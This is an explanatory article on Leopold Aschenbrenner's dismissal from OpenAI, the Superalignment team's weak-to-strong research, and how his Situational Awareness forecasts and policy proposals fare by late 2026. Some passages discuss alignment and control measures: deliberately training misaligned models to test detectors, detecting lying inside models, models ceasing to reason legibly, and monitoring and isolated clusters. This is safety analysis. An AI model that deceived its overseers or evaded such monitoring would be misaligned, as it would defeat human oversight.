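# Leopold Aschenbrenner: his dismissal from OpenAI, the Situational Awareness essays and the investment fund

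## Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner, and why did OpenAI dismiss him?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a writer and investor who grew up in Germany and worked on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until it dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", 165 pages of essays predicting that artificial general intelligence would arrive by about 2027 and that the US government would take charge of building its successors. He then founded an investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, to bet on his forecast. The fund reportedly peaked at $45 billion in assets in July 2026 and sold its public stocks to the investment firm Citadel in an emergency deal the same month.

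Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do anything a human brain can do. In the essays, Aschenbrenner uses a more practical test, which is whether AI could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence would come later, and means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Aschenbrenner's trouble at OpenAI began with the fear that a foreign government would do this.

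Aschenbrenner gave much of his account of his early career in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in June 2024. He skipped grades at a German public school, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian, with majors in mathematics, statistics and economics. At 17 he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe) that impressed the economist Tyler Cowen, who later advised him to skip graduate school. He did some economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, then joined the FTX Future Fund, a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff of four expected to give away billions of dollars. The Decoder reports that he started in February 2022 and left before FTX collapsed that November. He gave Patel a different account,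 saying that he had worked 70-hour weeks for almost a year and that "from one day to the next, it was all gone". He said he had not known of the fraud, though he had fallen out with Bankman-Fried over biosecurity grants that he thought were poor value.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problem of steering AI much smarter than its supervisors. It credited Aschenbrenner as a contributor, so he had joined by then.

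The team was worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the standard way of making a chatbot helpful and well behaved. People compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Aschenbrenner gave Patel the example of a million lines of complex code. A human rater cannot tell whether such a program does what the user asked or is safe to run, so the rating no longer provides the information that training needs. He described the team's task as finding the successor to RLHF.

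OpenAI planned to automate most of that task. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the harder cases. To get that first system right, the team would need a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

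To support this work, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023, to be spent over four years. Aschenbrenner said the company used the pledge to recruit many of the team's members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to that share, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them told Kahn that nobody had ever defined the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could strictly say that OpenAI had broken the pledge after ten months, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the company refusing a small team's requests during that time. OpenAI did not comment.

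One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of computing power from the start, and five others said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back when the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. He and Leike left in May 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

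### A small model teaching a large one

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023, with Aschenbrenner among its twelve authors. Because nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence, the researchers used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a large, strong model in place of the superintelligence.

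They began by training the small model on correct answers to some task and having it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling, the best the large model could do. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

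where "weak" is the small model's score and "student" is the score of the large model that learned from it. If the small model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is one half. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, errors and all, would score zero.

There is no obvious reason for the student to do better than that, since it is trained to copy the teacher. The researchers hoped it would because they thought a large model had already learned most of the relevant knowledge in its general training, so the labels would only have to show it which task to do.

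On 22 language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the performance gap. The researchers then changed the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was close to the student in size. Training a series of models of increasing size, each taught by the one before it, also improved the chess results.

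Students trained on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models did poorly, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This matters because reward modelling is the part of the experiment closest to how companies align their models, and the researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems. They also named two ways in which their test was easier than the real problem. A future model will have read so much human writing that it may find human errors easy to imitate, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also seen plenty of human-level work in its training data, while no such data exists for superhuman work. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, presented the method as a proof of concept and announced $10 million in grants for further research.

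Later work has confirmed the basic effect but has had trouble building on it. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, found the effect on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, but most of its attempts to strengthen it failed. In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that two of its researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on small models in a week, and that a group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 for about $18,000. According to The Decoder, those gains vanished in production. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 paper on reward models, similarly reports that methods that do well on familiar data remain fragile on new data.

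### The dismissal as Aschenbrenner tells it

His account comes from the same Patel interview, and he dates events only loosely. Sometime in 2023 he wrote an internal memo on OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the key secrets behind its algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, a major security incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members.

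As he understood it, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and within days those leaders made clear to him that they were very unhappy. The human resources department officially warned him for sending the memo to the board. He said the person who delivered the warning told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He acknowledged that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

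Aschenbrenner gave his managers other reasons to find him difficult. During the November 2023 crisis, he was one of the few employees who did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. He told Patel that the board probably should have resigned by then because it had lost the employees' trust, but that the letter failed to call for an independent board to replace it. He also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments and asked whether building core AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments fit the company's mission. OpenAI still promoted him, with Sutskever's warm support, a few months before firing him.

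In April 2024, someone at OpenAI took Aschenbrenner aside to talk with a lawyer, and he said the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman. Company representatives spoke to some of his colleagues, went through his digital records from OpenAI, and told him he was fired.

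OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. A couple of months after the Superalignment announcement, probably around September 2023, he had spent a day on a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI. He shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI, that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential in the document, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028.

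He replied that OpenAI had published a four-year planning horizon itself. This answer is fair but incomplete. In July 2023 the company said publicly that it wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and that superintelligence could arrive this decade, but it had not said that it was planning for AGI by a particular date. A reader could easily infer such a plan from the public statement, so the line revealed little, but a strict employer could still call it internal.

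Aschenbrenner said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo, meaning the warning he already had on file. When Patel conflated the memo with the document, Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying that the leak allegation concerned only the document.

By his account, OpenAI also raised lesser complaints. It called him unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He answered that it was a Google document more than six months old, which he had shared openly from his work account. OpenAI also objected that he had told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project, and it cited a private message to a friendly colleague on the same theme. He said he had thought such conversations were well within OpenAI's norms. He also said that several dozen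 former colleagues had since reacted to the story with disbelief, though people who choose to discuss a dismissal with the man concerned are not a neutral sample.

### OpenAI's side

The leak allegation became public first, in April 2024, when Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. The two were Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, second author of the weak-to-strong paper, who had moved on to research on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) later described the allegation as a leak to journalists. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's explanation mentioned only the three researchers, not journalists.

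OpenAI did not respond when the newsletter Transformer requested comment on his account of the dismissal for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It did respond to The New York Times in July 2024, for a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Liz Bourgeois, a company spokesperson, said, "We appreciate the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI ..." She added that OpenAI shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

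The natural reading of Bourgeois's statement contradicts Aschenbrenner's account, but the statement is narrowly worded. Bourgeois denied that his concerns led to his departure, but did not say whether he had received a warning for taking them to the board or whether that warning later counted against him. A company can honestly believe that it punished an employee's behavior rather than his opinion, though an employee who has just lost his job over it may see no difference.

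Both sides agree that he raised security concerns and that OpenAI ended his employment. The Times also reported as fact that he had sent the board a memo. The Information's source and Aschenbrenner both say the official reason for his firing was a leak. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the HR warning and the remark about racism, the lawyer's questions, the contents of the shared document, and the statement linking his firing to the memo. The remark about racism may have had a legal background, since the Times noted that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from working there because of their nationality. OpenAI presumably holds records that would settle much of this, including the shared document and any note of the warning. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team and calls him a friend, wrote in a blog post about the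 essays, also titled *Situational Awareness*, that he had left "under disputed circumstances".

### Which incident?

According to the Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and stole details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Digital Trends' summary of the Times report, *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, adds that board members also learned of it that month.

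The Times then wrote that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo after the breach. Morris wrote that the breach led to the memo. Aschenbrenner says he had already written the memo and shown it to others before the incident, and sent it to the board only afterward. The Times's account and his can be reconciled if the Times was describing only when he sent the memo to the board.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him right before his "cliff", the day a new employee's first shares become his own, which is customarily a year after the start date. If his contract followed that custom, he started no earlier than about April 2023. By then the break-in had already happened, and executives were disclosing it or about to. He could hardly have written a memo at OpenAI some weeks before the break-in, so the "major security incident" in his story may have been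 a different event. The Times took him to be alluding to the 2023 breach. According to a footnote in the published transcript, an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant, but the footnote gives no replacement. If there was a second incident, the Times report does not corroborate the part of his story that explains why he went to the board.

### The equity and the exit terms

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed its exit agreement, and that he refused because he wanted to be free to speak. According to Kahn, a non-disparagement clause let OpenAI take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company in public or acknowledged that the clause existed, and the company told staff they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote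 that he had been unaware of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing its paperwork.

Unlike most departing employees, Aschenbrenner had not reached his vesting cliff, so on the usual terms OpenAI was offering him shares he had not yet earned. That looks more like severance pay than a threat to take his property. He drew that distinction himself when Patel asked about it, but called it "pretty rough" to attach such conditions to equity people had already earned.

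OpenAI has since had a similar dispute. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" and defended the decision after they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report safety concerns. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they tell a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority about what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A memo on the theft of model weights might meet that test if it made the danger concrete enough, but the law would not cover sending a planning document to three outside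 researchers.

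## Why did he forecast AGI by 2027, and how is the forecast faring?

Aschenbrenner dedicated "Situational Awareness" to Sutskever and wrote that he had drawn only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". The first two essays make the forecast. The rest cover the computers and power stations that superintelligence would require, security, alignment and the government programme. The essays reached readers well outside AI research, and Ivanka Trump recommended them on X in September 2024. Harris wrote in *How did Leopold do* (2026) that they influenced many people's thinking about when AGI might arrive, including Harris's own.

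### Counting the OOMs

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay, Aschenbrenner began with the four years between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, since it could write a few plausible sentences but barely count to five, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, since it could write code and beat most students on standard exams. He then asked which factors had produced that improvement and whether they would grow as much over the next four years.

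His unit was the order of magnitude, or OOM, a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, had estimated that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which is 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation, so he treated them as a multiplier:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{algorithmic gain}$$

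Multiplying the two factors means adding their OOMs. He credited algorithms with another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

He thought training compute would very likely grow by 2 OOMs in the four years to the end of 2027, which would require a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered 3 OOMs plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more. He expected better algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. The combined range is 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess for the total was about 5, or a 100,000-fold increase. If GPT-4 took three months to train, that increase would let a leading company train an equivalent model in about a minute.

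That best guess of 5 OOMs is ten times what his own trend lines imply. He put the long-run growth of training compute at about 0.5 OOMs a year, and of algorithmic efficiency at about the same, which yields 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10,000, over four years. If algorithms supply 2 OOMs, compute has to supply the other 3, a figure he described only as plausible.

He also argued that if AGI comes soon at all, it should come this decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, but he reasoned that the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs instead of years, and that effective compute is growing unusually fast in the 2020s. Moore's law, the old trend in chip improvement, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even at its best, while he expected more than 10 this decade. Much of that growth can happen only once. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a cluster costs a noticeable share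 of GDP, and they can specialise chips for AI only so far. He wrote that if the present build-up fails to produce AGI, AGI might be a long way off.

### Unhobbling and time to think

Aschenbrenner forecast AI that could work like a colleague, and he thought more effective compute alone would only produce a cleverer chatbot. The rest had to come from what he called unhobbling, which means removing limits on what a trained model can do. Examples include letting a model work through a maths problem step by step instead of answering immediately, and giving it tools or a longer memory for the task at hand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that one GPT-4 base model solved 5% of METR's agent tasks, rising to 20% with the training OpenAI gave it before release and to nearly 40% with later improvements of this kind.

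He thought the largest remaining gain would come from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By his estimate, a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000. In 2024 ChatGPT could use only a few hundred tokens coherently on one problem. He set out what longer thinking would mean:

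| Tokens spent thinking | Equivalent human working time | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

To estimate how much the extra thinking time would help, he used a result from the board game Hex. Andy Jones had found in 2021 that about 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could make up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs more thinking time would help as much as roughly 3 OOMs more training. The analogy was loose, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner and most office work has neither, but he was right about the direction. Three months after the essays came out, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.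 In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) counts test-time compute among the forecasts that events have confirmed.

Aschenbrenner expected that if AI models could also use a computer and absorb a company's documents like a new employee, the result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project.

### Two objections to the trend lines

Aschenbrenner himself raised the first objection, that AI developers could run short of training text, a problem known in the field as the data wall. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while simply removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, left about 30 trillion. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but academic work suggested that the benefit almost disappears after 16 passes. Without something new, he wrote, progress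 would level off despite the investment.

Aschenbrenner answered that models were learning badly from the text they had. A model in training skims a maths textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, argues about them, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. He thought companies could train models more like students, and pointed to AlphaGo, which learned Go first from human games and then by playing millions of games against itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also guessed that data would not stop progress. Both were betting that researchers would invent a method in time, not extrapolating from a trend, and Aschenbrenner allowed "a very real chance things stall out". They have been right so far, since models like o1 learn partly by practising on problems and being rewarded for correct answers.

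Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, attacked the chart that accompanied the forecast. One axis showed effective compute, and another ran from preschooler to automated AI researcher. Marcus objected that the second axis assumed the conclusion, since nobody had measured a law connecting orders of magnitude of compute to these levels of ability.

Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison with children was "highly imperfect", but pointed out that scores on real tasks also rise predictably with scale. OpenAI had shown this for coding problems across a millionfold range of compute. Sceptics had also underestimated earlier progress. The best models scored about 5% in 2021 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Researchers surveyed at the time expected little progress, but the best score reached 50% within about a year and passed 90% by 2024.

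This is a good reply to anyone who expects test scores to stop rising, but it only partly answers Marcus's point. Test scores can rise smoothly while the ability to do a job, with its vague instructions and month-long projects, lags behind. Aschenbrenner relied on unhobbling to bridge that gap, and he called it the hardest part of the forecast to quantify.

### From AGI to superintelligence

The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, described what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. An AI system that can do AI research can help build a better one, which can do the research better still. Aschenbrenner stressed that this doesn't require robots or mastery of other jobs, because AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them on computers and interpret the results.

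He estimated that the chips available by about 2027 could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, and soon afterwards run them at many times human speed. A leading company had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He assumed that this roughly millionfold increase in research effort would speed up discovery only tenfold. Ten years of algorithmic progress, at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, would then fit into one year. The resulting gain of 5 orders of magnitude would be another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from systems already as good as expert researchers.

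The objection he took most seriously came from his friend James Bradbury, an AI researcher. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to academics' lack of computing power to test their ideas. If so, a hundred million automated researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting for computing time. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics had worked on the wrong problems and didn't know the companies' methods. He also argued that automated researchers would waste far less computing power. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

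Economists have a more general worry that ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this pattern across several industries in 2020. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on such models as an economist, accepted the principle but disputed the numbers. He estimated that algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years, while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold improvement in algorithms lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next such improvement needs only ten times as many, the process sustains itself.

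That calculation leaves out the growth in compute. By his own trend line, training compute grew about 100-fold over four years, and the compute for experiments presumably grew with it. Some of the progress he credited to a tenfold increase in researchers may have come from the chips. In an intelligence explosion, researchers multiply much faster than chips, so past progress may overstate what extra researchers can achieve. Bradbury's objection and the economists' are harder to answer in combination than separately.

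He also sketched a slower timetable in case the last tenth of a researcher's job proved hard to automate. In it, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, progress runs at three times its old pace or more in 2027–28, and the tenfold acceleration and superintelligence follow in 2028–29. This timetable is easier to check than the headline forecast because its first stage covers the present.

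### The forecast in late 2026

The deadline is the end of 2027, so as of December 2026 the AGI forecast has neither come true nor failed. The trends behind it have had more than three and a half years to play out since GPT-4's release.

Training compute has grown less than he expected, at least at one leading company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Aschenbrenner used a range of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4. Those Claude models therefore used at most about 2.5 to 12 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase of 0.4 to 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His trend line would give an increase of nearly 2 OOMs by now. Other companies have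 trained larger models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is roughly on his trend, but Kaplan noted that such outside estimates had typically been too high for Claude.

Aschenbrenner called algorithmic progress underrated in 2024, but it has been even faster than he expected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 OOMs, compared with his 0.5. Four years at that rate would bring 3.1 OOMs, slightly above the top of his range, so his total of 5 would need only 1.9 from compute. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper's estimate is based on benchmark scores and may include gains that Aschenbrenner would have counted as unhobbling. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

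Data centre construction has kept closer to his schedule than training runs have. In a later essay he expected the largest training cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production and cost over $1 trillion. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that several American data centres would pass 1 gigawatt during 2026, which fits his forecast for that year. His forecasts for 2028 and 2030 remain untested. Dubach also credits him with foreseeing that power would constrain the build-out more than chips would.

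Spending on AI has kept up with Aschenbrenner's forecast better than revenue has. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), wrote that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget, as Aschenbrenner had predicted for 2027. Aschenbrenner also expected revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Harris, who had Claude do most of the scoring, called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because the best figure in March was $60 billion. But March was a few months before the date Aschenbrenner had set, and an error of less than a factor of two is small compared with the growth he was trying to predict.

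In a letter to his fund's investors dated 24 November 2026, he made a bolder forecast, that the leading AI companies together would pass $1 trillion in annualised revenue by the end of 2027, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a detailed account for Tencent by 晓静 (2026). In one of his illustrations, 50,000 people each spend $20 million a year on Claude. That does come to $1 trillion, but it doesn't explain where so many customers of that size would come from in a year.

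Overall scores for the essays are mixed, partly because the scorers choose different predictions. In May 2026, Dubach counted eight predictions confirmed and eight falsified, with the successes in technology and infrastructure and the failures largely in politics. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade as companies kept their methods secret.

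### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecast centred on an AI system that can fully do a researcher's job, and agents have moved a long way towards it. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner's letter puts agent work at Anthropic at 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and code delivered per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents do about eight workdays for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, cautions that most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Hours and lines of code also measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful discoveries.

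METR tried to measure the discoveries in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The speed-up is close to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable and came on time, but it is far smaller than a 45-fold increase in code. He offered a reason in the letter: researchers with AI might write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and some decisions still need people. Bradbury had warned of the same bottleneck.

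Aschenbrenner thinks the bottleneck will slow the acceleration without stopping it. In his fund's model, 2027 brings two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. He expects automated systems to replace most human AI researchers by the end of that year, and "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He has therefore kept his date for AGI for two and a half years. He told Witt, for the profile *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), that 2027 would be the last year to feel "a little normal".

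Others have moved towards his forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Aschenbrenner in 2024, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

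These forecasts are less independent than they look. Patel and Aschenbrenner both cite METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project also relied mainly on an estimate for a single company. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

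## What did he want governments to do about AI, and who disagreed?

Aschenbrenner devoted four of his later essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, *Superalignment*, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*, to what would happen once governments took his forecast seriously. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give the country that has it decisive military power.
2. China can compete for it by stealing American model weights and algorithms and by building power plants faster.
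3. Making superintelligence safe will take time, which only a country with a secure lead can spare.
4. Private companies can't keep out the spies of a determined state.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, in a programme he called The Project, and he recommended that it should. He wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", and told Patel that he had very mixed feelings about a government project. But he called it the only sane option and thought it would be better to start early than late. The prediction could come true even if his premises are wrong, as long as officials believe them, but the recommendation would then be unsound.

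### Military power and the temptation to strike first

His example of a decisive advantage was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had far better technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the technological gap at 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as that gap did. He thought such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

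The nuclear claim is the weakest part. An attacker would have to disable nearly the whole arsenal on the first attempt. Even if an AI designed the equipment quickly, someone would have to build and test it first. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unknown frictions could slow things down.

Some of his strongest critics agree that superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage, and object to his plan for that reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage a US effort to build something that could disarm them. They would start with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps strike data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after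 the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They wanted governments to rely on it for deterrence while keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

Aschenbrenner had himself written in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before anyone pulled irreversibly ahead. He proposed offering China a deal once the US was clearly going to win, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. But the temptation to attack is strong well before that, while the outcome is still in doubt. Deterrence by sabotage is also difficult because each side must know how close the other is to a decisive lead, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't reveal better algorithms running inside it.

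### Can China keep up?

In 2024 Chinese factories could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's latest for the same performance. He thought China could afford this, because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and in a decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the US total.

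He expected American companies to keep an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, unless China stole the algorithms. Some people doubt that stolen methods would help much without their developers' practical knowledge. He replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the rest in an hour-long call.

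Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long commentary on the Patel interview, answered that America builds slowly because of rules it could change. He also thought Aschenbrenner had overlooked the option of recruiting China's best researchers. He noted that if China can steal the model weights, faster software research gives the US no lead until the US fixes its security.

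By late 2026 the best openly released models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by some months. Aschenbrenner had expected a gap of years if American companies kept their secrets. The secrets may have leaked, or Chinese researchers may have found equivalent methods themselves. In the second case, tighter security at American companies would delay China less than he hoped.

### Why he wanted time

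Aschenbrenner considered alignment an unsolved but solvable technical problem. In his plan, researchers would first align models somewhat more capable than themselves, using several partial methods. Experts can often judge work they couldn't have produced, and an AI assistant can point out suspicious parts. Good behaviour learned on easy cases may carry over to hard ones, as the weak-to-strong experiments had suggested. Researchers can also look for signs of lying inside a model and read the reasoning it writes before answering. Once researchers trusted these models, they would use them to do the rest of the alignment research, as the Superalignment team had planned.

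He worried about the speed of an intelligence explosion. In less than a year, companies might go from models that human feedback can train safely to models that nobody can supervise. The later models would probably stop reasoning in readable English, and the first serious failure might be catastrophic. He wanted safeguards that would still help if alignment failed, such as computing clusters with no outside connection and training data stripped of biology and chemistry. He suggested that monitoring might need as much computing power as the models themselves. He also thought a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check its work, which a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly not do.

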